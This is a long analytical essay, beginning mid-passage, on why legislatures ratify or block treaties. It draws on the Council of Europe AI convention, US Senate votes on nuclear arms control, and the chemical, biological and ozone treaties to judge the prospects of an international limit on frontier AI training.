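The two sides reversed roles on national security. The Americans wanted the convention to cover it, partly because governments that use AI for repression, such as China's, would then have to accept real constraints to join. The Commission could not agree because EU governments, which had insisted during the AI Act debate that security remain a national matter, gave it no mandate to negotiate on the issue. The Americans eventually gave in.

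Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. CAIDP records that in 2023 civil society groups asked negotiators either to leave national security unmentioned or to allow only restrictions set out in law, necessary and proportionate. They feared that a broad exemption would help authoritarian governments. The groups did help secure the wording on international law that Portugal later cited against the EU's claim to exclusive power.

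Under their own approval rules, the United States could not commit companies and the European Union could not commit security services, though each side wanted the other to do so. The text included both exemptions, which left it weaker than either side's opening position.

### Why have so few governments ratified?

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. It is binding in form but for now serves mainly as a signal, because its institutions have not started work. A government gets most of the good publicity when it signs. Ratification adds paperwork and a conference where other governments may gradually narrow that government's choices, perhaps while its competitors stay outside the treaty.

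That explanation is plausible, and another Council of Europe treaty offers a rough check on it. The convention setting up a claims commission for Ukraine opened for signature in December 2025. By mid-September 2026, nine states and the EU had ratified it (European Pravda, 2026), although it needs 25 ratifications to enter into force. European governments can evidently ratify a treaty within nine months when they care enough about it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI convention, because EU members such as the Netherlands could ratify the Ukrainian convention themselves but not the AI one. However, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU had signed the AI convention by October 2026, and none had ratified it.

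### How much of this carries over to frontier AI?

Governments' slowness to ratify a mild treaty doesn't show that a strict one has no chance. They may neglect the convention because so little depends on it, and a treaty that they thought would prevent a disaster could get much more of their attention. It would also meet much more opposition. The convention provides almost no evidence about which effect would be larger, because it required so little of companies and did not involve China.

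A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have almost no effect if the parties copied Article 3 of the treaty into their agreement. The article exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would fall under that exemption. An army could train a model above the limit under the defence exemption. Governments could address everything else with measures of their own choosing, possibly including voluntary guidelines.

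A frontier agreement therefore could not include the clauses that made the convention acceptable. Its central duty would be for states to restrain private developers before they release a model. American negotiators refused to accept even general principles for private companies, although the president favoured the treaty and the talks were among mostly friendly countries. That is fairly strong evidence that the obstacle was a lack of legal authority and support in Congress, which a change of president alone would not remove.

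The convention's other terms are also too loose for an agreement on frontier AI. Article 16 comes closest to setting a limit, but it only requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. National bodies oversee compliance, and no international inspectors check their work. A party can leave on three to four months' notice, which is about as long as a large training run can take.

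The EU's experience is more encouraging. It had passed the AI Act before it signed the convention, so the votes on the convention did not reopen the debate over what companies must do. A country that first adopted its own rules on frontier training could later approve a matching treaty in the same way. It would still face a hard vote, over the domestic rules instead of the treaty, but its negotiators would then know what they could promise. The American negotiators at the Council of Europe did not know this.

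## Why have legislatures passed some arms control treaties and blocked others?

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for asking a legislature to limit a technology its own country is racing to develop. Most of the public evidence comes from treaty votes in the US Senate, where approval requires a two-thirds majority.

Ratification results varied widely across five arms control treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty banned them underground as well. SALT II and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

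| Treaty and year of signature | President who signed | Senate vote | Margin against two-thirds | Time from signature to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 14 to spare | 7 weeks |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | None | None | Withdrawn after about 6 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 27 to spare | Under 6 months |
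| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 19 short | 3 years |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 6 to spare | 8 months |

### How a dispute over inspections shrank the 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small underground explosions were hard to identify because their tremors can look like an earthquake's. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

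The test ban talks stalled over how many inspection visits to allow. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the bargaining through declassified documents. The United States usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again in late 1962. By then American officials thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

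By early 1963 the two sides publicly disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. Khrushchev disliked allowing any inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Conservative Republican senators in the United States had insisted on an ironclad verification system since the Eisenhower years.

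Part of the American demand rested on a mistake. Data from underground tests in 1958 seemed to show that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. But the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Its work was so highly classified that no one found the error for several years.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. According to the Arms Control Association, this would avoid the question of inspections. The United States had suggested much the same thing three times since 1959. With underground tests left out, negotiators finished the text in under two weeks.

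Kennedy still needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, because the Senate would have rejected the treaty if they had testified against it. In April they had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing in all environments. They accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better American monitoring. The treaty largely ended radioactive fallout from the superpowers' tests, but it made underground testing routine, so both countries went on developing new weapons.

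Negotiators on AI could also leave out the activities that are hardest to detect. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, but secret military computing and training runs split across many sites are much harder to find. An agreement covering only the visible part would be easier to approve, but developers could move work to the part it left out. The 1963 treaty was still worth having because less fallout was a benefit in itself. A partial AI agreement might give each side some warning of what the other was building. But if the main danger is a highly capable model, wherever it is trained, negotiators who left out the hidden sites would give up much more than those in 1963 did.

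Daley describes how doubts about verifying an AI agreement could reinforce themselves. Governments that fear spying restrict inspectors' access, which makes compliance harder to confirm. Domestic opponents then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access. Some of their objections will identify real defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement. Senators without technical training may struggle to tell them apart, as they did in the test ban debates, when opponents emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. The method was real, but how well it would work was uncertain.

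### What senators charged for SALT II and New START

When Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, many senators already thought him soft on defence, partly because he had cancelled the B-1 bomber. A White House memo had warned the previous November that the administration needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes the administration's search for a senator whose expertise on defence the others would trust. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had presidential ambitions and opposed the treaty.

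That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but mainly wanted a larger defence budget. He and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5% when Carter had requested 3%, and in December Carter announced an increase of about 4%. Nunn was not fully satisfied, but was reportedly leaning towards the treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate.

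Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the SALT II debate, believes the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August 1979. Nobody can test that claim, but the treaty clearly lost momentum when a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba postponed the hearings late that summer. An AI treaty would face the same risk, because a Chinese move against Taiwan could end its chances in the Senate even if nothing about AI had changed.

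Obama expected an easier time with New START. Its terms resembled those of a 2002 treaty that the Senate had approved 95–0 under George W. Bush. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, supporters needed at least nine Republicans, and the key figure was Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Kyl wanted more money for the nuclear weapons complex. The administration promised $80 billion over ten years in May 2010 and raised this to about $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in November.

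Kyl opposed the treaty anyway, but the administration left its offer in place and won over other Republicans, including Bob Corker of Tennessee. Thirteen Republicans voted yes. John McCain obtained an amendment on missile defence but still voted no, so a concession does not guarantee the vote of the senator who asked for it.

The Senate rejected every amendment to the text of the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, since Russia would have had to accept each change. It put its demands into the resolution of consent instead, and the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists them. Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify that the United States could monitor Russian compliance and that he intended to modernise or replace American bombers, missiles and submarines. He also had to promise to seek talks on Russia's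 short-range nuclear weapons within a year.

These conditions bound the president but gave the Senate no power over Russia. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Defence spending worked as a concession because it could fund things the treaties did not limit. For example, a new submarine did not by itself break a limit on warheads. The obvious equivalents for AI would be public money for data centres or for military AI. But both would add computing power that inspectors would have to monitor, and a large enough exemption for military systems would defeat the purpose of a training limit. Kreps and colleagues argue that a senator who accepts an unrelated benefit, such as a new highway, can no longer say convincingly that the treaty is safe. Money for cyber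 defence might avoid both problems, since it would help protect the country if China cheated.

Military endorsement would also be a less reliable guide to an AI treaty than to a nuclear one. Senators could reasonably assume that the Joint Chiefs knew how many warheads the country needed. They could ask the Pentagon whether an AI limit would harm the armed forces, but many of the experts on what larger models will be able to do work for companies that the limit would restrict.

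### Why a dove pays more than a hawk

Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions that Carter and Obama had to offer a "ratification premium". They explain it with a mathematical model, in which a hawk is someone who puts a high value on power abroad and a dove is someone who would sooner spend the money at home. The benefit that any politician gets from military spending is

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

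where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f is the share its adversary spends, and g is how much the politician values international influence. A hawk has a high g.

Suppose both countries spend 20%, and a treaty would cut both to 10%. If the adversary cheats, it stays at 20%. The table gives the results for a hawk with a g of 1 and a dove with a g of 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from the model.

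| President | No treaty | Treaty, adversary complies | Treaty, adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Dove | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

A hawkish president benefits from the treaty only if the adversary complies. A dovish president, who wanted to cut spending anyway, benefits either way. If the president knows whether the adversary will comply but most senators do not, they can infer that the treaty is probably safe when a hawk signs it, but they learn very little when a dove does.

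A dovish president can solve this by winning the endorsement of a well-informed, hawkish senator. In the model, the endorsement is informative even if the president gave the senator something in return. The senator would demand more to endorse a treaty that the adversary was likely to break, so colleagues can judge the risk from how much the president gave.

That last step is the least convincing, because senators also demand more concessions to deny the other party a victory. Kreps and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily tell partisanship from hawkishness. When senators demanded more for New START after the 2010 elections, the reason was surely not that Russia had just become less trustworthy. Greater polarisation increases the extra concessions that senators demand from Democratic presidents, and Kreps and colleagues expect it to push those presidents towards executive agreements.

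The evidence comes from two paired comparisons, SALT I with SALT II and the 2002 treaty with New START. To get SALT I ratified, Nixon made promises to the military, including money for a new submarine and the B-1 bomber. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was determined to do these things anyway, so Nixon gave up little by promising them.

In a separate survey experiment in 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents then read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises, and the other half read that he had kept to existing policy.

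Conciliation toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by only 12. When respondents then learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost approval. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk pursued it, and more likely to see the hawk as a moderate.

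This is good evidence about how the public reacts to a unilateral gesture, but weaker evidence about how senators vote on a treaty, because voters may not be paying attention. In a Pew survey just before the New START vote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

Of the five treaties, the INF Treaty is the clearest case of a hawkish president winning ratification. It passed the Senate with 27 votes to spare, so no single senator was pivotal or could demand major concessions. Senators did add a condition barring later presidents from reinterpreting the treaty without further approval from the Senate or Congress. Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably helped, but so did the terms, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted inspections on its territory.

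Those terms depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a dove. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have the advantage only where leaders face competitive elections. An autocrat has little need to reassure voters, so a dovish one can act on a preference for cooperation. Gorbachev valued Reagan as a partner who could get a deal accepted in the United States. Goldfien finds the same pairing of elected hawk and dovish autocrat in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often such pairs fail.

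On this argument, an AI agreement would have the best chance under an American president with a hawkish reputation and a Chinese leader eager for a deal. An American president who had promoted rapid AI development would also find it easier to defend a limit on it. Trump might have this advantage because he revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report large training runs. In 2018, however, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that he had a hawk's advantage in his talks with North Korea.

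The model also assumes that the president knows much more than most senators. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups lobby on arms control, while many lobby on trade. These groups give legislators information that doesn't come from the president, and they give the president more people to satisfy. AI is closer to trade in this respect, so a hawkish president's signature would probably do less to persuade senators.

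### How the comprehensive test ban lost in 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on it for more than two years after the Senate received it, according to AIP (1999). In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, to ask for hearings. In late September they prepared a resolution calling for a vote, according to the Acronym Institute.

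Lott, who opposed the treaty, scheduled a vote for about two weeks later. Supporters had little time to hold hearings or bargain with undecided senators, and they soon realised they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement, and even some opponents, such as John Warner of Virginia, wanted to delay the vote. A deal to wait until 2001 failed on the day of the vote.

*Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (USIS Washington File, 1999) reports that only four Republicans voted for the treaty. It needed 67 votes, and to reach that number it would have had to win over Robert Byrd, a Democrat who answered "present", and 18 of the 51 senators who voted no. Senator Jon Kyl led the campaign against it. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban, and one senator called it "a form of unilateral disarmament" that would not stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

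Clinton campaigned for the treaty alongside present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, and 32 Nobel laureates in physics had publicly supported it. Kreps and colleagues conclude from their own cases that the chiefs' backing is necessary but not always sufficient, and the 1999 vote fits that view. The treaty was also harder to accept than the 1963 one because it would have banned underground tests, which the earlier treaty allowed.

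Supporters of an AI treaty could avoid the procedural mistake of 1999 by counting their votes before they demand a date for the Senate vote. Democrats won the Senate majority in the November 2026 elections, according to KSL's final count, so from January 2027 a Republican leader could no longer schedule an early vote to kill a treaty, as Lott did. Democrats would still need Republican votes to approve the treaty.

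### Why fifteen treaties do not give a success rate

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have signed since 1945. Congress approved 13 of them, including all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democratic presidents. The difference between the parties is not statistically significant. If the two failures were distributed at random among the 15 agreements, both would be agreements signed by Democrats about one time in seven.

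The list also gives little basis for predicting how long approval will take, even for a treaty that ends up with overwhelming support. Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, in 1974. The Senate approved it 98–0 in 1990, only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on stronger verification. A fixed training threshold in an AI treaty would probably be outdated after such a long wait.

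An approval rate of 13 in 15 would be a misleading guide to an AI treaty's chances. Presidents avoid signing agreements that they expect the Senate to reject, and the count omits the complete test ban that negotiators gave up in 1963. The rate also depends on which cases are chosen. Three of the five treaties compared above won approval, because the comparison deliberately includes both failures. Moreover, the 15 agreements mainly restricted weapons that governments owned, so senators did not have to decide whether to stop private companies from building their most valuable product.

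## What happened when earlier treaties regulated private industry?

A few treaties have gone further than nuclear arms control and regulated what private companies make. American chemical producers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then urged the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in 1997. American drug companies opposed the routine plant visits proposed in a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. DuPont and other makers of ozone-depleting chemicals resisted limits for more than a decade before accepting the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

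### Why chemical producers backed the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It also opens civilian factories to inspection, because many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, gives the example of thionyl chloride, a precursor of the nerve agent sarin that manufacturers also use to make pesticides, dyes and plastics.

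The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with lighter duties for those with more civilian uses. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden estimated how much of American industry each part would cover.

| Chemicals | Main threshold | American sites or companies covered |
|---|---|---|
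| Schedule 1: weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | None given | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: direct precursors with limited commercial use | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect precursors with wide commercial use | 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

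The companies mainly feared for their trade secrets. Inspectors would come from many countries, and a plant's blueprints or process data could be worth a lot to a foreign competitor. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, warned that losing such information "can cripple even a giant company". In 1991 Carnahan thought the draft treaty did too little to deter spying. The planned inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), could dock inspectors' pay or dismiss them, but not impose criminal penalties. Inspectors would also normally have immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

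In return for accepting inspections, the chemical industry helped write the rules. It joined the talks in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fred Webber, the trade association's president, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' concerns. It then helped develop the rules on inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, from the Federation of American Scientists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration also tested its reporting forms on companies.

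The resulting rules were fairly light for most firms. Biden said about 90% of the roughly 2,000 companies covered would only have to fill in a form, and that oil refineries and plastics makers would have no obligations. Plants facing routine inspections could negotiate agreements to protect their secrets. If another country demanded a special inspection, American officials would negotiate with the inspectors over which places and records they could see.

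Staying out of the treaty would also have cost the industry money. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that do not join, a penalty that American negotiators had insisted on. The trade association estimated that the restrictions could put about $600 million of exports a year at risk. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, linked the industry's support to the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries like Iran. The industry surely had a commercial motive, but that made its support more dependable.

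The chemical industry lobbied hard for the Chemical Weapons Convention. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes a senior executive who promised "unwavering support" and said that senators acted surprised to hear it from a chemical company. Jesse Helms, the committee chairman, replied that the industry's association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large companies cope well with regulation and even benefit when it keeps smaller competitors out. Biden called such figures out of date and pointed to the treaty's production thresholds. Biden's argument was stronger, because few small firms make 200 tons of a chemical a year, but Helms was right that the association could not speak for everyone the treaty covered.

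President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. The committee reported it in September 1996, but supporters lacked the votes and the Senate put off its decision. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force.

The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the U.S. Senate (1997) instead attached 28 conditions that bound the president, including several that protected industry. If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and caused it losses, the United States had to withhold half its annual dues until the OPCW waived the inspector's immunity or the company was satisfied. The president also had to certify every year that limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and drug firms. Before the parties added a chemical to the lists, he had to report on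 the likely effect on American industry. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised to carry out the conditions without giving up his constitutional powers.

In one condition that could matter for an AI agreement, the Senate declared that it intended to consider militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons only as Article II treaties. Senators may therefore resist approving such limits by ordinary legislation, although a 1961 statute still allows it.

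The industry's support probably mattered less than the government's security concerns. *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a 1996 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, says that the United States negotiated the treaty mainly for security and that industry took part to protect its own interests. Most of the Senate's longest conditions dealt with intelligence, military defences and compliance by other countries. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, announced his support on the day of the vote, after Clinton promised in writing to consult the Senate about withdrawing if the treaty helped chemical weapons spread. Still, the industry's backing deprived opponents of a potentially powerful argument, that the treaty would ruin American businesses.

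The treaty also required little sacrifice from the armed forces. Rotunda points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons by 2004. Senators could therefore accept inspections and bind other countries without giving up a weapon the military wanted to keep.

### Can foreign inspectors enter a private plant?

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of sites that a country has declared, and for challenge inspections, in which one member country demands a search of any site in another. In the United States, a treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the government to get a warrant from a judge before searching private property without the owner's consent.

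Critics objected most strongly to challenge inspections. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) quotes Robert Bork, a conservative former judge, who warned that a foreign state could have an American facility inspected without the grounds needed for a search warrant.

Rotunda, a law professor, set out the fullest version of this objection, relying on *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a law that let safety officials inspect workplaces without a warrant. Inspections under the convention would be more intrusive, so Rotunda argued that they must be unconstitutional too.

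The Court allows some inspections without a warrant in industries that the government has long regulated closely, such as liquor, firearms and mining. Rotunda did not think this exception would cover inspections under the convention. The law in the leading case on mines, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), required inspectors to visit every mine at set intervals, spelled out the safety standards, and required officials to go to court if an owner refused entry. Rotunda found none of these safeguards in the convention.

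Rotunda added that loopholes made the searches harder to justify. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court had rejected compulsory drug tests for political candidates in Georgia, partly because candidates could easily evade them. The convention lets inspectors examine trucks leaving a site but not private cars, although a car boot could hold enough nerve agent to kill many people. Rotunda also argued that trade secrets are property, so the government would owe a company compensation under the Fifth Amendment if an inspector stole them.

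The government had commissioned a reply to such objections before the treaty was finished. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, concluded that a carefully written law could make most inspections constitutional. Congress could regulate plants with the most sensitive chemicals so closely that routine inspections would need no warrant. Government contractors could waive their rights as a condition of their contracts. Stockton also wanted the law to bar courts from stopping an inspection but let companies sue for damages afterwards. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that a similar ban in an early version of the implementing bill was unconstitutional.

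Congress chose to require warrants for inspections that owners refuse. The Senate made this a condition of its approval, and the rules are now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. American officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one if they show that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, which for some plants means random selection by computer. Officials don't have to show that they suspect the company of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

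The law also bars inspectors from looking at pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it, and it prohibits sending samples abroad for analysis. Companies can seek compensation from the American government if an inspector takes their property. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

These rules answered the main objection to routine inspections. Rotunda had written before Congress finished the law, and even the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* acknowledged that opponents had won the criminal warrant requirement. But Hersey and Ventura thought officials would probably lack the evidence to get such a warrant for a challenge inspection, and Stockton had warned that a judge's refusal could put the United States in breach of the treaty. The treaty's final text reduces this risk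 by letting a government take into account its constitutional duties on searches. No American judge has had to settle the matter, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Congress also passed the law late, in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty. American companies did not start filing their declarations until 2000. By then, the United States had been bound by the treaty for almost three years without fully carrying out its duties.

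An AI treaty could use the same approach for routine visits to registered data centres. A surprise visit to an unregistered site would be harder, since the best evidence for a warrant might come from secret intelligence or from the Chinese government. Copying the limits on research data would not work, because inspectors checking a training run would need to see the developer's records of it. The warrant rules also limit most chemical plants to two routine inspections a year, and a developer could start and finish a large training run between two inspections.

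### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any action. Carnahan calls these arrangements "purely symbolic". In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. The American government wanted to draw on the chemical weapons inspections, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996).

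Drug and biotechnology companies had more to lose from an inspection than most chemical producers. A few stolen cells of a microbe that a company has spent years developing can be enough to grow more of it, which could give a competitor much of the product. Inspectors would also learn less, because a small stock of germs can quickly be grown into a large one in the same equipment that makes vaccines, whereas a chemical weapons programme needs tons of material.

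The draft protocol offered companies considerable protection. Its routine visits were meant to check that declarations were accurate, and the host government would decide how much access to give. The American drug industry's trade association still opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions, under strict controls. Drug companies also had less reason to compromise, because they faced no trade penalty like the one that worried chemical producers.

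In July 2001 the Bush administration told the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that it could not support the draft verification protocol, even with changes. It said the protocol would not detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Most of the other governments taking part had been ready to continue negotiating from that text, but the talks collapsed and no protocol reached the Senate.

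The companies' objections were only part of the reason. Two months later, The New York Times revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The government considered this work legal but would not have wanted to explain it to foreign inspectors. It also doubted that any inspections could verify a ban on germ weapons.

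Drug companies probably had more influence in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration favoured a protocol but opposed random visits. By 2001 the US government had enough reasons of its own to reject the draft. The companies' opposition made that easier, but the draft might have failed even with their support.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science but promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont and its customers then opposed further limits, and around 1981 the company scaled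 back its search for substitutes.

The CFC industry's position changed in 1986. Scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to decide on new rules. American producers expected regulation at home and did not want European competitors to escape similar rules, as many had in 1978. In September 1986 an industry coalition that included DuPont said it would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production. DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

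The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s, but it gave producers time to adapt, bound their foreign competitors to the same rules, and limited trade with countries that stayed out. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to lose the business. The protocol relies on governments to report production and trade, so foreign inspectors don't have to enter plants.

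The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 on 14 March 1988. Ten days earlier, DuPont's chairman had written to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The company did not promise to end CFC production until 24 March, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over much of the Northern Hemisphere. This order of events does not fit the popular account that DuPont made the vote possible because it already had a substitute to sell. In 1987 it had no finished replacement for most uses, though the prospect of profitable substitutes surely made regulation easier to accept, and DuPont later earned money from them.

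DuPont's position mattered more here than the drug companies' did in 2001, because the American government had no competing security interest. Some officials in the Reagan administration opposed strict limits on economic grounds. If DuPont, the largest producer, had joined them, the American position would probably have been weaker. The government could also carry out the treaty under an existing law, the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first rules to do so in August 1988.

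The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority of the parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they used this power to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. Senators had unanimously approved the treaty without knowing what its future limits would be. This is encouraging for an AI treaty with an adjustable threshold, but it helped that everyone expected alternatives to exist by the time stricter limits took effect.

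### Would AI developers have the same reasons to agree?

Chemical and CFC producers accepted regulation when they could protect their main business and their secrets, and when staying outside the treaty would cost them sales. Most of these conditions do not hold for a limit on AI training.

| Condition | Chemical producers | Drug companies | CFC producers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty leaves their main business alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
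| They can comply without exposing their main secrets | Mostly | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| They would lose sales if their country stayed out | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the treaty restricted trade |
| The treaty would bind foreign competitors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if China joined |

The largest difference between frontier AI developers and the companies regulated by earlier treaties is how much their business depends on what the treaty would restrict. Chemical companies did not sell nerve gas, and DuPont could survive without CFCs, but a frontier AI developer's most valuable product is its next model. A training limit would let developers keep selling their existing models, so it would reduce future growth more than current revenue, but investors who have paid for that growth would still object.

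A developer's substitute might be a way to get the same ability from less training compute. This would help the company but could defeat the treaty's purpose, because a model that reached a dangerous level of ability with less compute could be just as dangerous. A good CFC substitute, by contrast, did less harm to the ozone layer.

AI developers seem closer to drug companies than to chemical producers in how much they could lose if their secrets leaked, because someone who copied a model's weights would have most of what the developer spent years and billions of dollars to produce. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring of sources such as electricity use and chip exports, with site visits as a backup. This would expose much less confidential information than frequent inspections,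 but inspectors would still need to visit suspicious sites, where the risk to secrets is greatest.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the OPCW as a model for involving industry, and AI developers could copy this more easily than any other part of the chemical industry's experience. The companies know far more than governments about how a training run works, and could test inspection rules before a treaty took effect. But chemical inspectors check for known substances, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that the OPCW's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, while AI changes so quickly that its inspectors would need to keep revising theirs. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier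 developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Many qualified candidates would have worked for the companies they inspected, or would hope to.

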